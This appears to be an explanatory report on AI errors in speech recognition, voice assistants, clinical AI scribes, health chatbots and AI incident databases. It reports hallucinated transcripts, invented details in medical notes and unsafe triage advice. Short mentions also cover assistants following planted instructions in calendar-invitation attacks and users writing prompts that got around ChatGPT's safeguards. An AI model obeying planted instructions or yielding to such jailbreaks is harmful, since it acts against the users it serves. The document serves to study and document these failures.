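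The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so region could have contributed. But in Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few features of African American Vernacular English, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. This suggests that dialect was an important cause. The recognisers' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words each group used, so vocabulary was not the problem. The gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the software had trouble with pronunciation.

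In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer recognisers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the lowest and highest word error rates in English.

| Speech | Best recogniser | Worst recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with non-native accents | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Speakers aged 50 and over | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| Children | 18.2% | 29.4% |
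| Utterances of fewer than six words | 38.7% | 73.9% |

People who transcribed samples from the whole benchmark, which also covers three other languages, had an average error rate of 4.7%. Recognising children's speech is therefore still a serious problem, and testing with artificial voices hides it. One recogniser had an error rate of 3.7% on computer-generated children's speech but 21.7% on real children saying the same things.

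The results for accents and age are encouraging but narrow. The older group started at age 50, so it included many people whose voices had hardly changed. For older Chinese speakers, error rates ranged from 18.6% to 52.6%. The English accents were non-native, so the test can't show whether the gap found by Koenecke et al. has closed.

Recognisers also have trouble with dysarthria, unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) found that every system tested made more errors as the impairment became more severe. It left out single-word commands, which people who find speaking difficult may prefer.

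### Two household incidents

In May 2018 a family in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said the speaker had misinterpreted a word as "Alexa" and later speech as a request to send a message. According to the company, the speaker then asked aloud who should receive it and matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list. It asked for confirmation and interpreted another stray word as "right". The wife said she had heard no warning.

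Each step was unlikely, but the errors weren't independent, because the software treated everything said in the room as part of the same exchange. The confirmation, meant to catch mistakes, relied on the same recogniser that had just made several. Amazon reported in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa, so even a very rare sequence of errors is likely to happen in some home.

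In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge. It suggested touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, which can cause an electric shock or a fire. Her mother was in the room, and the girl did not try it. The software had recognised the request correctly and found a web page that matched it, but it did not account for the danger or the possibility that the person asking might be a child. Amazon said it had corrected the error, but removing one answer leaves other dangerous suggestions on the web.

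### Assistants rebuilt on language models

In 2025, Amazon introduced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models, and Google announced that its Gemini assistant would replace Google Assistant on most phones. The best evidence of what these changes do comes from tests of speech recognition, not of the complete assistants.

Some old errors have become less common. When speakers mixed English with Chinese, Japanese or Korean in the tests by Tay and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had error rates of 7.2% to 9.4%, compared with 12.0% to 29.6% for Whisper, a dedicated speech recogniser. Language models can also use context to guess unclear words. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) found that recognisers with a language model attached made fewer errors at every level of severity of dysarthria. But in the test of commercial systems, general models that process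 both sound and text did no better than conventional recognisers at one level of severity when used with their default settings.

Guessing from context can also add words that nobody said. Tay and his co-authors cut recordings off in the middle of a sentence or word, as a bad connection might. They warned that a recogniser may complete the sentence, so an assistant could act on "delete all" when the person said only "delete". Depending on the recogniser, invented content affected 6% to 12% of the English results for these recordings and 21% to 39% for very short utterances. Whisper made such errors too, so language models did not introduce them, but a wrong word can have more serious effects when an assistant can do more.

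Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error rate for English-speaking children and the highest for short English utterances, at 73.9%. Short commands such as "stop" and "next" are common at home and offer little context for recognizing the words. The 73.9% figure somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because one wrong word in a two-word command already counts as a 50% error rate.

Recognisers that take written instructions have a further problem, which is that their accuracy can depend on how the instructions are worded. Researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to transcribe speech in ten different wordings that all meant the same thing. The wording made almost no difference in English, but for Chinese children the error rate had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points across the ten wordings. A developer could therefore make the recogniser much worse for some users by rephrasing an instruction that those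 users never see.

Language models may make a repeat of the coin incident less likely, since they can recognize when a page describes something dangerous. But they can also follow planted instructions, as the calendar invitation attacks showed.

### Why a home is harder than a laboratory

Most speech tests use one person at a time, fairly close to a microphone, but people at home interrupt each other. *Decoding disparities*, a study of nurses' conversations with patients at home, found that Amazon's general recogniser had a word error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than 11. The study attributes the difference mainly to words that the software recognised correctly but assigned to the wrong speaker. A voice assistant that makes this mistake might treat a visitor's remark as its owner's answer.

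In tests by Tay and colleagues, the average error rate on English read aloud rose from 4.1% to 9.5% with simulated room echoes, and to 15.8% when the simulated microphone was 4 to 16 metres away. For ordinary conversation, echoes raised it from 19.9% to 31.9%. The researchers changed one condition at a time, so their results don't measure how much worse recognition gets when several conditions combine, as when a child calls from across a kitchen while the television is on.

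Unlike radiologists, people at home aren't trained to recognize a system's mistakes, and they may not even know what their speaker does with a recording. In a survey of 116 smart-speaker users cited by Schönherr and colleagues, almost half didn't know that the company stored their recordings, and only a few had ever deleted one. Guests and children usually haven't agreed to be recorded. The speaker's mute button would protect them, but it also turns off hands-free control, the reason most people buy the device. In another study cited in the same paper, most participants said they would rather unplug the speaker than press the button, partly because they didn't trust it.

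## Free text in clinics: transcription, notes and chatbots

Clinics now use software that transcribes consultations and drafts the notes, and many people describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor. If a voice assistant sets a timer for fifty minutes instead of fifteen, somebody usually notices within the hour, but a mistake in a medical record can stay there for years. Doctors who weren't at the consultation may base treatment on it.

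### Sentences nobody said

Unlike a classifier, which has to choose from a fixed list of labels, a text generator can produce any sentence at all. A modern speech recogniser writes its transcript one piece at a time, treated here as one word. It gives each possible next word a probability based on the recording and on the words it has already written:

p(transcript | recording) = p(w₁ | recording) × p(w₂ | w₁, recording) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂, recording) × …

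When someone speaks clearly, the recording largely determines each word in the transcript. A pause or background noise contains little information about words, so the next word depends more on the text already written. After "thank you for", the word "watching" is fairly likely whether or not anybody is speaking.

When transcription software invents a sentence that nobody said, engineers call it a hallucination. Hallucinations are harder to spot than misheard words. A reader can often guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence has normal grammar and spelling and looks just like the accurate sentences around it.

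In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens with Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI. They took interviews with 437 people in the United States, some with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke), and cut them into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds each. They ran the segments through Whisper twice in spring 2023 and looked for extra text that changed between runs, since invented text tends to differ each time. When one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl in the first run and one about egg wash in the second.

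The researchers confirmed by hand that 187 segments, or 1.4%, contained invented text. The true share is probably higher, because their method misses invented text that is identical in both of Whisper's transcripts. They judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful. Some described violence, some attributed a made-up relative or illness to the speaker, and others imitated video presenters or linked to websites.

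Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Pauses are one likely reason. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. In the researchers' statistical model, this extra time without speech alone raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, which would take the rate from 1.2% to about 1.5%. Something else about aphasic speech may account for the rest of the gap.

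Word error rate can't measure invented text in a recording where nobody speaks, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. In a long consultation of 2,000 words, an invented ten-word sentence raises the rate by only half a percentage point.

### Whisper in hospitals

By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool the company Nabla had built on Whisper, according to *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Schellmann also co-wrote the Whisper study. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla had trained its version further on medical language, so the 1.4% figure doesn't apply to it. The company said it knew about the problem and was working on it, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

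Nabla also erased the recordings, for what it called "data safety reasons". This protects patients if somebody breaks into the company's servers, but it removes the only independent evidence of what people said. If the recogniser invents a medicine and the note-drafting program copies it, the note and the transcript agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error. The doctor might remember that nobody mentioned the medicine, but a colleague who opens the record a year later has no way to check. Outside researchers can't measure the tool's error rate in real consultations either. A clinic could reduce both risks by keeping each recording until the clinician has signed the note, and a small random sample for longer.

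### Later recognisers

By December 2023, Whisper had improved and still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues found that six systems from other companies invented none for those segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. Other companies' systems have since shown it too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, on noise recordings for which the correct transcript was empty, and they wrote text for 25% to 29% of the files. The researchers' own system did so for 4.5%, but the researchers had also chosen the test files.

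Later versions of Whisper still write text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which Whisper large-v3 did this for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same model on another set of such recordings. The rate evidently depends heavily on the sounds researchers pick, and neither figure applies to a consultation, where people are talking most of the time.

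Engineers can reduce the problem considerably. Aparin and colleagues cut their figure to 27.33% by adjusting the network's internal signals while it ran, though this made it slightly less accurate on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no such loss. These fixes don't automatically reach products that clinics have already bought. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that developers train other speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass its errors on to them.

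### Notes drafted from consultations

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to check and sign. The draft can leave something out, add something or change the meaning even when the transcript is perfect.

Ontario's government approved 20 companies to sell AI scribes to doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that, before the approval, evaluators had noticed inaccurate notes from most of these companies' products. The test consisted of two simulated conversations. Nine scribes invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health, according to Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026). A minister replied that these errors came from testing, not from doctors' offices,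 but about 5,000 Ontario doctors already used scribes (Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*). Two conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, but the weakness in recording mental health details is unlikely to be one company's fault, since 17 of the 20 products shared it.

A much larger audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models listed possible errors in each note, set aside those that seemed unimportant and tried to refute the rest. They failed to refute at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no patient records, which they might have in a clinic. Records might have prevented the invented names, sexes and dates, and the figure is 24.8% without those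 errors.

The table gives examples of four types of error the audit found.

| Type of error | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | No diagnosis |
| Invention | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | An allergy to aspirin |
| Wrong negation | The patient's knees were swollen and red | The patient denied swelling and redness |
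| Plan recorded as done | The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing | The clinic had done the tracing that day |

The false allergy was in the note of a consultation about chest pain. If the patient was having a heart attack, a doctor who trusted the note might have withheld aspirin, a standard early treatment. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone.

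The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When the researchers told the AI reviewers to accept possible errors more readily, the share of possible errors they confirmed in a sample rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they checked, but they also accepted all 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected. The strict count may be too low, or clinicians may tend to accept anything flagged as an error.

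The most common type of error also varies between audits. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit and 54% to 86% in earlier ones that Fox and colleagues reviewed. Much of this difference may come from how each team decided which missing details mattered. In a pilot, doctors who judged 356 of their own AI-drafted notes found omissions in 18%, close to the 15.4% in this audit.

Error rates per sentence look more reassuring than rates per note. In the largest study of this kind, which was affiliated with a company that sells scribes, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found unsupported content in 1.47%. If errors are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

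1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The same doctors found that the notes omitted important content from 3.45% of the transcript sentences. Omissions are particularly hard to correct, according to *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026). A clinician can question a strange sentence on the screen, but has to remember the conversation to notice a missing one. Automated checking may not help much. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models were not much better than chance at detecting omissions.

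### A missing "two"

In one consultation from the audit, a doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note left out the "two" and gave the dose as 500 mg up to four times daily:

dose in the consultation = 2 × 500 × 4 = 4,000 mg a day

dose in the note = 500 × 4 = 2,000 mg a day

A patient who followed the note would get half the intended dose of paracetamol. If the pain continued, another doctor might conclude that the full dose had failed and prescribe a stronger drug with more side effects. A dose alert would not go off, because 2,000 mg is well below the limit.

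The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, since 8,000 mg a day can cause severe liver damage, but a dose alert could catch that mistake. Errors that produce an ordinary-looking dose are the most likely to go unnoticed.

### What doctors gain

American physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 review. In a randomised trial of 238 physicians, those who used an AI scribe (DAX Copilot or Nabla) rated their workload significantly lower than those who worked as usual (*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*). In a before-and-after study, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe (*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*). That study had no control group, so the fall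 could partly reflect the season or enthusiasm for a new tool.

The evidence that scribes save time is weaker. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that in simulated appointments, scribes cut documentation from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2% but did not significantly shorten the encounter. Clinicians spent some of the saved time checking and editing the drafts. A study at several sites found only modest time savings and slightly more patient visits per week. Scribes may therefore help mainly by making the work less tiring and letting doctors look at the patient instead of the screen.

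An AI scribe isn't worth using if it saves time by encouraging doctors to skim its notes. Nobody knows how many errors clinicians correct before signing, but one company's study offers limited evidence. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the company's AI-written notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. The automated reviewer probably flagged some notes wrongly, but clinicians may also have missed real errors, as radiologists did when software gave them wrong suggestions. If a third of drafts contain errors and clinicians correct 80% of those drafts, about 7% of signed notes will still contain an error. According to C.D. Howe Institute (2026), the Ontario auditor recommended that clinicians confirm they have reviewed a note before it enters the record. This makes somebody responsible for the note but doesn't show how carefully they read it.

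Notes written by clinicians contain errors too. In a comparison by a company that sells AI scribes, reviewers found unsupported statements in 31% of the AI-written notes and 20% of the physicians' notes on the same visits. The reviewers only answered yes or no for each note, so these figures don't show how serious the errors were. Another team gave five standard cases to 11 scribes and 18 people. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes were AI-written, scored the people's notes higher on every aspect of quality. On this evidence, careful clinicians still write better notes than scribes do, but none of these studies tested tired doctors finishing their notes late in the evening, who may do less well.

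### Chatbots and the people who use them

Clinicians who use AI scribes have medical training, but patients who ask a chatbot for advice usually have to decide without it what to mention and which parts of the answer to trust.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do next. Some used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R, and a control group used their usual sources, such as a search engine. The table gives the results reported in Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026).

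| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The models had enough medical knowledge to name the condition in nearly every case, so most of the loss happened in the conversation. For the right condition to reach the user's final answer, the user has to give the important details, the model has to draw the right conclusion from them, and the user has to recognise it among the other suggestions. With invented figures of 60%, 95% and 60%,

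chance that all three steps succeed = 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 34%

Improving the model's medical knowledge from 95% to 100% would raise the result by less than two percentage points.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports problems at each of these steps. People often didn't know what to mention, and they struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. The models also changed their answers after slight changes in wording. Two people described the same severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital. The other called it a "terrible" headache, and the chatbot suggested lying down in a dark room.

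About half of the mistakes seemed to come from missing information, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. One person reported severe stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. The user is only partly to blame. A doctor would have asked where it hurt, and Bean argued that a chatbot should too.

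OpenAI says its newer models are much better at health questions and ask follow-up questions about six times as often. Asking more questions would address one of the main causes. But these figures are the company's own, and Bean's study doesn't show how people would do with today's models.

### Tests of newer triage advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented in 16 variations. The system recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of all the emergencies. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

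The researchers also added remarks from relatives or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7, usually towards less urgent care. If 5% of recommendations would have changed without the remarks, about 38% would change with them. The estimate is uncertain (the confidence interval for the odds ratio is 3.7 to 36.6), but even 3.7 is a large effect for a remark that doesn't alter the patient's condition.

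Other results are better. ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians about the urgency of children's cases 76.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for another chatbot, Grok 3 (*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*). The study used the physicians' ratings as the correct answers, so it did not measure what happened to the children. It also concerned triage by hospital staff, who know which details to record. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, found that the tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of cases and overestimated it in 8% to 29%. None of the studies it covered reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools, but such events would be rare, and a study can easily miss a patient who follows bad advice and then goes to a different hospital.

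### Counting errors and counting harm

Transcript audits are the best way to identify the kinds of error a product makes, if someone kept the recording. Auditors can run the same consultations through several scribes and trace each mistake to its source. But no clinic used the notes audited in the largest comparison, so they can't show which errors a doctor would have corrected or which would have changed a patient's treatment.

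Trials show how a tool affects the people who use it. The scribe groups in the randomised trial had 48,349 visits, which is enough to measure physicians' workload. But the researchers asked about errors in a survey instead of auditing the notes. If an uncorrected error seriously harmed one patient in every 10,000 visits, about five patients in those groups would be harmed, and a doctor who had missed the error couldn't report it.

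Simulated cases have a known right answer, so researchers can count dangerous advice without putting anyone at risk. Bean's study combined them with random assignment, so it is good evidence about how people and chatbots work together. But its participants weren't ill. A patient with real gallstones can say where it hurts when a chatbot asks, but may also be frightened, in pain or hoping to hear that it is only indigestion. Researchers would have to follow real patients after they consult a chatbot, including those who stay at home, to learn how these differences affect the outcome.

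## Incident databases: what the counts can and cannot show

Audits, trials and simulated cases each test a few products under conditions that researchers have chosen. Incident databases instead collect cases where AI harmed someone or nearly did, wherever they happened. Reported incidents in the AI Incident Database, the best known of these, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. How much of that growth is new harm depends on how cases get into the database and how much more people use AI.

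### How cases get in

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project that started in 2020. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and editors decide whether it describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a lawsuit or recall follows, editors add it to the existing record, so it doesn't raise the count. Editors check that the source supports the record but don't investigate whether the source is right.

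The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1,618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Editors retire a number when they merge duplicate records, so the database probably holds slightly fewer incidents than that.

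The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection with much less human work. Its software starts from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. Language models then label each article about an AI-related event as describing an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. The OECD does not independently verify the stories, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

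In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, nearly 12 times the AI Incident Database's July figure. Part of the difference comes from the hazards. Recent entries include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts. Neither had harmed anyone, so the total is not a count of harms.

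NHTSA's crash register is based on reports required by law instead of press coverage. Since June 2021, the agency has required the car makers and operators it names to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect on June 16, 2025. They cover crashes that kill someone or send someone to hospital and, for driverless cars, crashes after which a vehicle needs a tow. The companies write the reports, and NHTSA can follow up with questions or an investigation. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 through June 2025 in which an automated driving system, as opposed to driver assistance, had been on.

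The FDA's MAUDE database collects reports of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause one if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while reports from doctors and patients are voluntary. The FDA publishes these reports without confirming that the device caused the problem. As with recalls, the fault may have nothing to do with the learned software.

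### Six ways to cause harm

In the CSET report *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Hoffmann looked for patterns in the AI Incident Database. She included deliberate harm as well as accidents, whereas Arnold and Toner's earlier CSET report had classified only accidents. She derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied in detail. Because those cases were not randomly selected, she then tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents.

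| Mechanism | Intended? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | An app built to make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | Yes | Forum users imitated celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | Yes | Users wrote prompts that got around ChatGPT's safeguards |
| AI failure | No | False face matches led to wrongful arrests |
| Failure of human oversight | No | Drivers stopped watching partly automated cars |
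| Integration harm | No | A working program gave Starbucks staff unpredictable shifts |

AI failures, meaning errors, breakdowns or biased output, contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). In 48 cases (24%), Hoffmann couldn't tell whether somebody had built the system to do harm or misused an ordinary one. The categories overlap because an incident can have several mechanisms. She found that most incidents were unintended.

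A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so AI failures probably contributed to between 38% and 51% of the incidents in the database. Other uncertainties are harder to measure. Hoffmann assumed in unclear cases that the harm was unintended, which raises the count of unintended harms. News coverage may lower it, since she suspected that reporters pay more attention to misuse than to integration harm.

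One oversight failure involved voice recognition software that ETS, a testing company, used to catch people who took an English test on behalf of immigrants to Britain. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. A reviewer who heard one recording at a time might not have suspected that the software was unreliable, but anyone who saw the 97% flag rate should have suspected it.

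Hoffmann concluded that no single remedy can address all six mechanisms. Better testing can reduce AI failures, for example, but does little to stop reviewers from accepting whatever the software suggests. She also concluded that the risk of harm is only weakly related to a model's capabilities, because many cases involved simple systems built for one purpose. The cases show that such systems can cause serious harm, but measuring how risk depends on capability would require knowing how often people use simple and advanced systems, which the database doesn't record.

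### A rising count and a falling rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Here is an invented example for a program that drafts medical notes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 10 million | 20 million |
| Serious harms per million consultations | 10 | 7.5 |
| Serious harms | 100 | 150 |
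| Share recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 |

Recorded incidents triple, although the risk per consultation falls by a quarter and harms grow by only half. If use and reporting had stayed the same, the 30 records would mean the program had become three times as dangerous. Someone who sees only the last row can't tell which of these happened. In a real example, Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the rate per mile across its fleet was falling.

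The OECD points out that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news. This rate measures incidents per news event, not per use, so a wave of stories about AI companies' profits would lower it even if AI systems were no safer.

NHTSA's register doesn't count uses either, so when NHTSA released its first data in 2022, it warned against using them to compare the safety of manufacturers. Espeland (2026) presented the same 1,493 crashes that Wiacek had counted, and likewise told the audience that "no safety claims are being made".

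### Cases that go missing and cases counted twice

A count also reflects where editors look. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incidents to the AI Incident Database, and 13 of the titles mention Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there, then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was still useful because media outside Kosovo had given many of these cases little or no attention.

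Wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English get attention more often, and Atherton and McGregor think they are probably overrepresented. Seven of the 12 new entries about driverless or partly automated cars concern Waymo, but fame can explain only part of that because Waymo also has the largest fleet.

Editors add some incidents to the database years after they happen. In 2026, they added the June 2021 arrest of Kimberlee Williams, allegedly a wrongful one based on a face recognition lead in Maryland. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the yearly totals keep changing, even for past years. A chart of incidents by year may therefore understate the totals for the most recent years.

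Duplicates have the opposite effect. The OECD's software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. It also compares each new event with the 10 most similar ones already in the collection, which should catch some duplicates. But a crash and a lawsuit filed a year later could still count as two incidents in the OECD's collection and one in the AI Incident Database.

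The counts depend just as much on what each source treats as one event. Waymo's June 2026 recall filing described 13 drives into freeway construction zones. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for Waymo's drives into closed zones that spring, and NHTSA's crash register doesn't cover drives that end without a collision.

Near misses are absent for a similar reason. The AI Incident Database accepts one only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It would count a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects the problem and shuts itself down. A near miss also qualifies if a driver grabs the wheel in time, but few drivers would tell a journalist about it.

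Harms that nobody recognises as caused by AI are the hardest to count. In 2016 Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire with microphones. An evaluation in 2024, cited by Hoffmann, found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day. As a result, officers set off and arrived later for emergency calls and were less likely to arrest anyone. A caller who waited longer could not have known that ShotSpotter was part of the reason. Researchers found the delays only by comparing response times across many calls.

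### Cars, cameras, hospitals and homes

Driving is by far the best documented of these settings. In April, IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that the agency's order was the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. Because of that order, researchers can compare almost 1,500 reports on automated driving, including many of minor collisions that newspapers would not have covered.

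American police have no comparable national duty to report false face matches. Hoffmann found at least 11 wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the AI Incident Database, and a researcher has counted at least 16. These cases became public mostly because somebody sued or spoke to a reporter, so the true number is unknown.

Hospitals must report device injuries, but the device rules generally don't cover software that only drafts notes. Only one of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concerns hospital equipment, a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke in 2023. None of the 148 titles mentions an AI scribe or a voice assistant.

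Yet an audit found errors in nearly a third of AI-drafted notes, and in tests, television woke some smart speakers by mistake every few hours. Most of these errors harm nobody, so they don't belong in an incident database. But with so many notes and speakers in use, some have probably caused harm.

Some invented figures show how much reporting could matter. For a harm to enter a register, somebody has to notice it, connect it with the software and report it. Suppose the chances of these steps are 99%, 99% and 95% for a driverless car's crash, and 30%, 20% and 5% for harm caused by a mistake in a medical note:

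crashes recorded = 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 93%

note harms recorded = 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.3%

Equal numbers of harms would then produce about 300 times as many records for cars. Cars can also kill people in ways that a smart speaker can't, so reporting accounts for only part of the difference between these settings, and the counts alone don't show how much.

Reporting varies even among car makers. NHTSA noted that some companies can report crashes faster because their cars transmit data automatically, while others first hear of a crash from a customer's complaint. A maker with better data may therefore file more reports for the same number of crashes. Even so, connected cars don't guarantee a full count, as the gaps in Tesla's data showed. Companies have also sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this.

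The 2025 rules make the register cleaner in some ways but harder to interpret. Several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information, which removes duplicates. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists a $1,000 threshold for property damage, which should keep out trivial scrapes. But companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, as NHTSA explained in a May 2026 notice. If a company files nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. Consumer Reports objected that the changes did not meaningfully address underreporting. If the count falls after June 2025, the cars may have become safer, or companies may have had to report fewer crashes under the new rules.
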